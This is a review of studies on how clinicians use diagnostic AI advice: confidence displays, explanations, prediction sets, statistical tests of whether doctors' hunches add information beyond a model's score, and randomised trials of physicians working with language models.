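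Format probably has its own effect, but nobody has isolated it well. Spitzer's experiment changed the quality of the advice along with the format, and the annotation studies used different images, readers and error rates from the heatmap studies. Xu and colleagues ran a cleaner test, holding the diagnosis constant, right or wrong, and changing only how the system presented it. They found no significant difference between formats in doctors' accuracy.

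In most of these experiments, anything that made people follow good advice more often also made them follow bad advice more often. Step-by-step explanations and annotations on brain scans may be exceptions. Doctors need some sign of which advice to doubt, and a displayed confidence figure is meant to provide one.

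## What happens when doctors are shown a confidence level

A confidence figure should help a doctor decide how far to rely on the system for each patient. The doctor should lean towards the system's answer when the figure is high, because the answer is probably right, and rely more on their own judgement or order another test when the figure is low.

### The harm from a wrong figure

Suppose a breathless patient has either pneumonia or heart failure, which are equally common in patients like this one. The doctor correctly thinks it is heart failure and is 70% sure. The system diagnoses pneumonia and displays a confidence of 95%.

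If the system is right 95% of the time when it states 95% confidence, its answer has a likelihood ratio of 95/5 = 19 in favour of pneumonia. The doctor's odds of pneumonia rise from 30/70, or 0.43, to 8.1, which is a probability of 89%. Changing the diagnosis to pneumonia would then be reasonable, even though it is wrong for this patient. If the system is right only 60% of the time when the screen shows 95%, the likelihood ratio is 60/40 = 1.5. The probability of pneumonia then rises to just 39%, so the doctor should stay with heart failure.

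This calculation assumes that the doctor and the system make their mistakes independently. If both have looked at the same X-ray, the system's answer adds less information. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists wrongly treated a system's predictions as independent of what they already knew. The radiologists also gave the predictions too little weight, and on average did no better with them than without them.

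*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, tested how misleading confidence affects ordinary people. The 184 participants answered 20 logic puzzles. After each, they saw a simulated system's answer, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own answer. The system was right on ten puzzles. Seeing its advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles where the label was helpful (high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one), but by only 2 points on the seven where the label was misleading. People tended to accept wrong answers labelled high confidence and reject right answers labelled low confidence.

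Fregosi and colleagues call the helpful labels "calibrated", but even a well-calibrated system is sometimes wrong when it states 95% confidence. Helpful and misleading labels were also almost equally common. The experiment therefore shows how readily people follow a label, but not how they would treat a system whose labels were usually reliable.

Even an accurate confidence level may not improve decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people decide when to trust a system that predicted incomes, but their decisions got no better. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) explains that this was because people also struggled with the cases in which the system had low confidence. A doctor who correctly distrusts the system still needs a better way to reach a diagnosis.

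### Chest X-rays with high and low confidence

Prinster and colleagues (2024) varied the confidence figure, the explanation and the correctness of the advice in one experiment. They recruited 220 American physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training. Each read eight chest X-rays with a short clinical note, then saw advice from a simulated system and could accept, edit or reject it. The advice was right for six of the eight.

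Half of the study's design concerned explanations. Some physicians saw a box around the suspicious area of the X-ray, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's.

| Advice | Explanation | Physicians right | Average time on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Box | 92.8% | 19.0 seconds |
| Right | Typical example | 85.3% | 22.7 seconds |
| Wrong | Box | 23.6% | 19.6 seconds |
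| Wrong | Typical example | 26.1% | 23.5 seconds |

The box made physicians significantly more accurate when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, which happened in far fewer cases, the difference was small and could be due to chance.

The displayed confidence was a random number from 65% to 94%. When the advice was correct, the other physicians did better with a box than with a typical example only if confidence was high (80% or more), whereas radiologists did so only if it was low. Prinster and colleagues suggest that high-confidence advice with a box particularly swayed non-specialists, while radiologists were particularly sceptical of low-confidence advice that came with only a typical example. The boxes were also drawn more precisely at high confidence, so the displayed number may not explain the whole effect.

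The researchers measured trust by how quickly physicians aligned their diagnosis with the advice. Physicians did this faster when shown a box, whether the advice was right or wrong, which looks more like reliance without checking than good judgement. The confidence level had no significant effect on how useful physicians found the advice or how sure they felt of their own diagnosis.

Because the confidence figure was random, it could not have helped anyone tell right advice from wrong. Also, no group saw advice without a figure. The experiment can therefore show that stated confidence changes how physicians respond to an explanation, but not whether an accurate figure would make them better at diagnosis.

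### Probabilities and tumour locations on breast scans

Two papers from Onur Asan's research group come closer to that question. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) examines how much detail a system should give. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) examines mental load and displayed confidence. Both appear to analyze the same experiment, since they report the same 28 clinicians, stages and starting values for trust, so they don't count as independent evidence.

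The clinicians, 17 of them radiologists, classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They classified ten images unaided, then ten with each of four displays of the system's advice, each more detailed than the last. The system was 81% accurate. Clinicians were more accurate with any of the displays than unaided, but the extra detail did not help. The table compares each fuller display with the bare suggestion. Trust, mental demand and stress are given in points on five-point scales.

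| Display | Accuracy | Trust | Mental demand | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each diagnosis | +0.5 points | −0.05 | −0.04 | +0.21 |
| Probabilities and tumour location | −7.3 points | +0.06 | −0.18 | +0.39 |
| Probabilities and location, with areas of high and low confidence | −6.8 points | −0.15 | −0.11 | +0.21 |

Only the two falls in accuracy and the 0.39-point rise in stress were statistically significant. Clinicians also took longer with the most detailed display and found it harder to understand. Adding probabilities made them rate the system as less accurate, perhaps because "benign" alone sounds more certain than "benign, 70%". Their own accuracy hardly changed.

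Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so tiredness or a harder set of images could have caused the falls in accuracy.

The 2025 paper also found that when the displayed confidence was below 90%, clinicians trusted and agreed with the system less, and took longer to decide, than when they saw no figure. A low figure should have these effects, although images that make a system unsure may slow doctors down anyway. The abstract reports that high confidence substantially increased trust, but the increase was only 0.10 points and could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.169).

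Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that high confidence led to overreliance and made clinicians less accurate, but their paper may have two *p*-values the wrong way round. Accuracy was 1.5 points lower with high confidence (*p* = 0.020) and 8.7 points lower with low confidence (*p* = 0.675). For every other outcome, the estimates for high and low confidence were about equally precise, so the larger fall should be less likely to be due to chance. If the *p*-values are swapped, there is no good evidence here that high confidence did harm, and the lower accuracy at low confidence may just mean that those images were difficult.

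### Asking doctors to judge the system themselves

A hospital could tell doctors to think about whether the system is right, instead of showing them a confidence level. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tried this with 20 physicians in Japan. Each physician read 20 medical histories that a widely used program had collected from real patients, along with the program's list of ten possible diagnoses for each case. They had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses. Half the lists contained the correct diagnosis. Ten of the physicians also had to say, for every case, whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list.

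Asking physicians whether the list contained the correct diagnosis didn't make their own diagnoses more accurate. Those who were asked diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They judged the list correctly 61.5% of the time, and most of their errors were saying it contained the correct diagnosis when it didn't. They said the diagnosis was there in 87 of 100 judgements when it was, and in 64 of 100 when it wasn't.

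At the end, the physicians who had been asked estimated the program's accuracy at 72.5%, and those who hadn't estimated it at 45%. With so few participants, this difference could also be due to chance. Sakamoto and colleagues describe the 72.5% estimate as roughly 30% too high. The program's actual accuracy was 50% on the 20 cases and 45% on the 381 cases they were drawn from.

Physicians who judged a list correctly were much more likely to get the diagnosis right (54.5% compared with 20.8%). However, 87 of the 123 correct judgements were of lists that contained the answer, compared with only 13 of the 77 incorrect ones, so the physicians had often just read the right diagnosis. The difference is therefore weak evidence that better judgement of the system leads to better diagnoses.

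The question gave them no information about when the program was likely to fail. In an earlier drone simulation that Sakamoto and colleagues cite, people did perform better when the system warned them they were trusting it too much.

### Accuracy overall and on similar cases

In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) recommend telling physicians how accurate a diagnostic system was on past cases like the present one. They base this on a study of 272 people, who made better decisions when told the system's accuracy on similar cases, but not when told its overall accuracy.

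*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of American adults recruited online, not physicians. Their average age was 37. After ten practice rounds, each participant judged 40 people, guessing from facts such as age, education and job whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year.

| Help from the system | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Suggestion only | 79.0% |
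| Suggestion, after learning that the system is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Suggestion with the system's confidence for this person | 82.5% |
| Suggestion with its accuracy for similar people and overall | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people with no help. An overall accuracy of 80% is the same for every case, so people can't use it to decide which suggestions to doubt. An ordinary confidence figure did at least as well as accuracy on similar cases, though the summary of the 2026 paper doesn't mention this.

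That summary also describes accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the system was wrong but confident, which the original results don't support. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that half of the system's errors came with a high figure. On those errors, both groups that saw a figure for each case followed the wrong suggestion more often than people who saw only the suggestion. The similar-cases group did so slightly less often than the confidence group, but the difference wasn't significant. On errors with a low figure, both groups followed the system less often.

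The gains amount to one or two extra correct answers in 40, and participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, which doctors seldom do. Accuracy on similar cases is still attractive for medicine because a hospital could calculate it from its own patients, but there may be too few similar cases of a rare disease for a reliable figure.

### Cues that raise trust in good and bad advice alike

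Doctors may also respond to signs of reliability that aren't numbers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a language model's advice raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation and 34% of the time when it didn't. Those who had been right resisted wrong advice 35% of the time when it came with a citation and 92% of the time when it didn't. The citations seem to have worked like a high confidence label, even on wrong answers, though the answers with citations may have differed in other ways.

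Showing uncertainty can also raise trust. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that a system had drawn on spinal MRI scans. When they could also see where the system was uncertain, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. These changes are improvements only if the physicians still noticed the bad outlines, which trust scores and review times don't measure.

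In a study of radiology readers working with a language model, the readers also used its advice better when the model was confident. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that their odds of using the advice adequately were 3.8 times as high in those cases. This may be partly because confident answers are more often right, and right answers are easier to use well.

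### Words and prediction sets

"Probably pneumonia" may be easier to take in than "pneumonia, 75%". Fregosi and colleagues chose words for their puzzles because people disagree about what percentages mean. Some studies treat 75% as high confidence and others as medium. But words are vague too, and a doctor can't check whether "probably" is well calibrated without knowing what percentage it stands for. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* cites an experiment in which people accepted a system's answers less often when the wording was hedged, but were no more accurate. Fregosi and colleagues cite only one study, from 2015, on how words and numbers affect clinicians' reliance.

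An algorithm can also convey uncertainty with a prediction set, a list of possible answers that is longer when the algorithm is less certain. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports a randomised trial on three everyday tasks, including naming objects in photographs. On all three tasks, people were more accurate with prediction sets than with fixed-length lists. Both kinds of list contained the right answer equally often, so the advantage must have come from the sets being shorter on average or from their varying length.

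No comparable trial with clinicians seems to exist. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) leaves testing with radiologists to future work, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that it is still unclear how prediction sets affect decisions compared with other displays. There are reasons to doubt that the result would carry over. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for cervical cell samples with labels from several experts. The sets reliably included the right class but often added unlikely ones. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists were more likely to follow a wrong suggestion when the advice was a differential diagnosis. A prediction set, which is also a list of diagnoses, might have the same effect.

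Of these displays, a confidence figure for each case has the best evidence behind it, ahead of a single overall accuracy figure, but that evidence comes mainly from studies in which lay people guessed incomes. The closest test with clinicians had 28 participants and found no gain in accuracy from adding probabilities. A better test would give doctors the same advice, some of it wrong, on the same patients, and randomly assign them to see a calibrated confidence figure, a prediction set or neither.

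## Whether a doctor's hunch adds to the system's figure

Even a perfectly calibrated figure reflects only the information the system received. A doctor who has met the patient may have noticed something that isn't in the record, or may just have a bad feeling. The feeling adds to the system's figure only if, among patients given the same probability, those who worry the doctor turn out to be ill more often than the rest.

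Suppose a system gives each of 100 patients a 10% chance of serious disease, and ten of them have it. Their doctor is alarmed about 20 of the 100. If two of those 20 are ill, the alarm adds nothing, because their rate of disease is the same 10% the system gave. If six of the 20 and four of the other 80 are ill, the alarm separates patients with a 30% chance of disease from patients with a 5% chance.

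Comparing the doctor's accuracy with the system's would not show that the hunch adds information. In the second case, the doctor is right about 82 patients, having worried about six who were ill and not worried about 76 who were well. Someone who called all 100 patients healthy would be right about 90. The doctor makes more mistakes but still has information that the system's figure leaves out.

### A test for added information

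Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turned this question into a statistical test. Let *X* be the information available to an algorithm, *Y* the outcome (1 if the patient is ill) and *Ŷ* the doctor's judgement. The test starts from the assumption that the doctor adds nothing:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid X, \hat{Y}) = P(Y = 1 \mid X)$$

*X* can be a model's probability or all the findings that the model uses. If *X* is the findings and the data contradict the assumption, no algorithm that uses only those findings can capture everything the doctor knows.

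The test works like this:

1. Pair up patients who are identical in *X*, or as similar as possible.
2. Count the doctor's errors across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the doctor's judgements of the two patients. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, for example 1,000.

If the doctor used only *X*, any difference between the judgements for two patients with the same *X* would be due to chance, and swapping those judgements would not increase errors on average. If the real judgements contain fewer errors than almost all the swapped versions, the doctor must have been using information beyond *X*.

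#### Patients with internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with bleeding from the stomach or bowel in the emergency departments of three American hospitals. For deciding who can safely go home, guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts about the patient, including blood pressure, pulse and two blood tests. The researchers treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction of a bad outcome, which meant an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of patients had a bad outcome.

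| Who goes into hospital | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone with a score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone with a score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

A simple rule to admit everyone with a score above 1 would have missed hardly any more patients than the doctors did and sent more of the others home. On accuracy alone, a hospital might conclude that it could do without the doctors' judgement.

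The test suggested that the doctors were using relevant information beyond the nine facts. The researchers found 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine. A pair is informative only if the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one had a bad outcome. There were 44 such pairs, and in 42 of them the doctors had admitted the patient who had the bad outcome. Choosing at random would have got about 22 right, and the chance of doing this well by luck is below 1 in 1,000.

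This is strong evidence that the doctors knew something the score left out, but not that they knew a lot. In the other 956 pairs, swapping the decisions did not change the number of errors, presumably often because the doctors had admitted both patients.

The doctors' extra knowledge may not have been a hunch either. Alur and colleagues mention that the score ignores blood-thinning drugs, which can make bleeding worse. A doctor finds out about these drugs by asking, and a developer could add the question to the score. A language model that reads the whole record has far more information than the score's nine facts, so the doctors' advantage over this score doesn't show that they would add anything to a modern system.

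The definition of a bad outcome may also have favoured the doctors. Suppose a patient has a moderate bleed that would have stopped by itself. The patient may get an urgent procedure if admitted, or recover at home with no bad outcome recorded, so either decision can look correct. At these hospitals, a specialist rather than the emergency doctor usually decided on the procedure, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for decisions that affect the outcome.

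### Feelings in intensive-care notes

Hospitals seldom record how a doctor felt about a patient, so Ghassemi, Al-Hanai and colleagues (2018), in *How is the Doctor Feeling?*, used the wording of notes as a substitute. They took ten years of intensive-care records, used software to score each day's notes as positive or negative, and compared the scores with the number of scans and X-rays that day. After they adjusted for other factors, more negative notes were associated with more imaging. The link was strongest at the beginning of a patient's stay, when doctors had the least data. According to MIT News' *Doctors rely on more than just data for medical decision making*, the link held only up to a point, and doctors ordered fewer tests when they felt very negative about a patient.

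Ghassemi told MIT News that doctors are "tapping into something that the machine may not be seeing". The study suggests that doctors act on something missing from the measurements in the record, but it can't show that they were right to, because they controlled the outcome themselves. For example, a doctor who lost a patient last month might feel uneasy about everyone who resembles that patient. If the doctor then wrote gloomier notes about them and ordered more scans, this would count as evidence of intuition in the study, even if they were no sicker than anyone else.

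To find out whether a doctor's feeling is informative, researchers have to compare it with something the doctor doesn't decide, such as whether the patient dies, among patients who look equally ill in their records. *Sentiment Measured in Hospital Discharge Notes Is Associated with Readmission* comes closer to this. Among general medical patients, a one-standard-deviation increase in positive wording was associated with a death rate about 20% lower, after adjustment for social and demographic factors and an overall measure of illness. But negative wording can also report facts, such as that a patient's cancer has spread, and adjusting for an overall measure of illness is unlikely to remove the effect of all such facts.

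The software also makes mistakes. *From Sentiment to Signal* reports that programs trained on consumer reviews and social media misread medical notes, where a negative-sounding phrase such as "no further deterioration" is good news. Their scores correlated with clinicians' ratings of the notes at only 0.28 to 0.46, compared with 0.62 to 0.84 for tools built for clinical text.

### Combining 3% with a sense of alarm

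If a doctor's alarm adds information, Bayes' rule can combine it with the system's figure, such as a 3% chance that a patient will be diagnosed with a serious disease in the next two months. In the Spanish general-practice study by Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues, GPs had felt alarm about 59.3% of the patients who got such a diagnosis and 20.6% of those who didn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.9.

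Multiplying the patient's odds of 0.031 by 2.9 gives 0.089, so the GP's alarm raises the probability from 3% to about 8%. Reassurance has a likelihood ratio of 0.51 (40.7% divided by 79.4%) and would lower the probability from 3% to 1.6%.

The 8% is correct only if the system's figure and the GP's hunch are based on different evidence. Suppose the patient has lost weight without trying to, and this raised the system's figure from 1.1% to 3%. If the weight loss is also the only reason the GP felt alarmed, multiplying by 2.9 counts it twice, as de Dombal's program would have done with a rigid abdomen and guarding. Of 1,000 patients like this one, 30 would be ill, but the calculation predicts 82.

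Overlap is usually partial, so the calculation needs the likelihood ratio of alarm among patients who have the same probability from the system.

| Likelihood ratio of alarm among patients at 3% | Probability after alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 (the system already knew everything behind the alarm) | 3.0% |
| 1.5 | 4.4% |
| 2 | 5.8% |
| 2.9 (no overlap) | 8.2% |

If a clinic refers patients above 5%, whether this patient goes to hospital depends on a number that nobody at the clinic knows.

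In the Spanish data, adjusting for age, symptoms and a few other facts lowered the odds ratio between alarm and serious disease only from 5.6 to 5.3, so those facts explain little of the link. A system that reads the whole record would account for more of it. GPs also ordered extra tests after feeling alarm, which may have inflated the ratio. The right ratio for this patient is probably below 2.9, but the study can't show how far below.

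A clinic could test whether a doctor's hunch adds to the system's figure by having GPs record whether they feel alarmed or reassured about each patient before they see the figure. The clinic would later compare how many patients in each group were ill within each band of probability. This would take thousands of patients, because among 1,000 patients with a 3% probability of illness, only about 30 would be ill.

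### When doctors do the combining themselves

In practice, doctors look at the system's figure and adjust their own opinion rather than multiplying odds. Agarwal and colleagues studied 227 professional radiologists to see how well this works. The radiologists read chest X-rays with the image alone, with the system's probabilities added, with the patient's clinical history added, or with both. The system had not used the history, which consisted of the referring doctor's reasons for the X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results. The study measured accuracy as agreement with reference diagnoses from five experienced chest radiologists.

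On average, the clinical history improved the radiologists' performance but the system's probabilities did not, even though the system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists can therefore have information worth adding to the system's figure, though in this experiment that information came from the written clinical history, not intuition.

The radiologists' own probabilities moved towards the system's figures. Its help improved their answers when its predictions were very confident and harmed them when its predictions were uncertain. It also improved their answers when the radiologists were unsure and harmed them when they were confident.

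Agarwal and colleagues trace this pattern to the two errors mentioned earlier. Radiologists who give the system too little weight still benefit from it, but less than they could. Treating its prediction as independent evidence is more harmful. Suppose the chance of pneumonia is 50% before the X-ray, and a shadow on the image makes the radiologist and the system each 70% sure of it. Treating these as separate pieces of evidence gives odds of 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.4, or 84%, although both judgments rest on the same shadow. This double counting can make radiologists less accurate with the system than without it.

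The researchers then used the system's prediction to work out how each case should be decided. For most patients, the best choice was either the system alone or the radiologist alone. If radiologists had correctly combined the system's prediction with their own judgement, a radiologist with the system's help would have been the best choice for many more patients. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reanalysed assessments of 324 of the X-rays by 159 radiologists. Choosing between the system, the radiologist and the radiologist with help brought the stated probabilities about 2.5 percentage points closer to the reference diagnoses than always using the best single option. That gain assumes that radiologists' time is free. As the cost of their time rose, the best policy became using the system alone.

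#### Early trials with language models

The radiologists saw only a number for each disease. A language model can also give reasons and answer questions, which might make its advice easier to combine with a doctor's own view. Goh and colleagues (2024) tested this in an early randomised trial. Fifty physicians diagnosed written cases with their usual resources, and some could also use GPT-4. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports median diagnostic reasoning scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, so the physicians gained little from using a system that scored much higher than they did.

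One explanation was that the physicians didn't know how to prompt a language model. The task may matter too. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a later trial with 92 physicians, GPT-4 raised scores on patient-care decisions by 6.5 points, though each case took about two minutes longer.

#### A model that compares its reasoning with the doctor's

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 and the same type of case as Goh's trial, but changed how doctors used the model. The doctor and the model each analysed the case. The model then produced a table of their agreements and disagreements, with a short critique of each diagnosis, and the doctor could discuss it. The researchers randomly assigned 70 physicians to see the model's analysis either before or after giving their own.

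| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then saw the model's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the model's analysis first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Both groups did significantly better than physicians with conventional resources. Everett and colleagues attribute this to the collaborative design, since GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both trials. But the two trials had different participants, and only 8% of those in the later one had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in Goh's trial. The 75% is also the first-answer score of the group that answered before seeing the model's analysis, so part of that group's rise to 82% could come from taking a second look at the case. No group saw the model's diagnoses without the critique, so the trial can't show whether the discussion helped or the physicians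 simply adopted better answers.

Neither group did better than the model alone, and the obvious reason is that the physicians and the model read the same text. As in Microsoft's simulation, the physicians never saw a patient, so they had no information on which to base a hunch that the model didn't also have. Trials with written cases can show whether doctors interpret the same facts better than a model does, but not how much a hunch formed at the bedside adds.

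#### Certified software that saved time

Prof. Valmed is a language model that the European Union certified for medical use in March 2025. *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (MedPage Today, 2026) describes the ALLIANCE trial, in which Johannes Knitza and colleagues randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to use either Prof. Valmed or their usual resources. Each physician diagnosed three published cases of rheumatic disease, first without help and then with it. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists.

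| | Prof. Valmed | Usual resources |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right, before help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| First diagnosis right, after help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Right diagnosis among the first three, after help | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The figures for doctors' accuracy before they had help come from Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Looking things up in the usual way improved the first diagnosis as much as the software did but took more than twice as long. The difference in the first three diagnoses could be due to chance. With only three cases, one unusually hard case would change all these percentages considerably.

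The software alone was also right in 33.3% of cases, so it could help much less with these cases than GPT-4 could in the other two trials. The average confidence of physicians who used it rose from 39% to 57%, while their accuracy rose by 11 points. The researchers also found signs of substantial overreliance and little underreliance, the opposite of what Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists. Physicians may defer more when a case is outside their specialty, as it was for most physicians in ALLIANCE.

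### Ways to use both

The trials suggest that just showing a doctor the system's answer is a poor way to combine their judgements. Three alternatives keep the judgements separate for at least part of the process.

A hospital can ask the doctor to record a diagnosis, a confidence level and any sense of alarm before the system's answer appears. The system then can't influence the hunch, and the hospital can measure what the hunch adds. With data from enough patients, a formula can combine the hunch with the system's figure and correct for overlap between them, which the radiologists failed to do in their heads. But a doctor who has already committed to an answer may be slower to accept a better one. In Everett's trial, physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, though not significantly higher overall. Xu and colleagues found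 no significant effect of the order on doctors' final accuracy.

The system can also critique the doctor's reasoning, as in Everett's trial, but this works only if the system forms its own opinion first. The physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the model was instructed to disregard them at the start. In a sample of 29 of these cases, the model's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. A physician who took the model's agreement as confirmation would often have been seeing their own answer repeated. Developers can prevent this by having the model complete its analysis before it receives the doctor's answer. Critiques can also do harm. Physicians' scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the model's analysis,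 but fell in 12.

The third option is to compare the two answers and send only disagreements to another doctor. This saves time, but no one reviews the cases in which both are wrong in the same way. Suppose the doctor and the system are each judging whether patients have a particular disease, and the doctor is right 80% of the time and the system 85%. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 29% of patients and are both wrong about 3%. If they are misled by the same findings, they could disagree on as few as 5% and both be wrong about 15%. A low rate of disagreement may therefore be a sign of shared errors. Doctors who see the system's answer before giving their own will also disagree with it less, so the comparison should use a judgement they recorded beforehand.

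Reviewers also need a way to find out whether the doctor or the software was right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined software that flags possible clots in the lungs, in everyday use. When radiologists first rejected a flag, the same disagreement never appeared on a follow-up scan. This could mean that the radiologists later agreed there was a clot, or that the software no longer flagged one. Later agreement doesn't show which of them read the first scan correctly, so the reviewer should examine that scan without knowing which answer came from the software.
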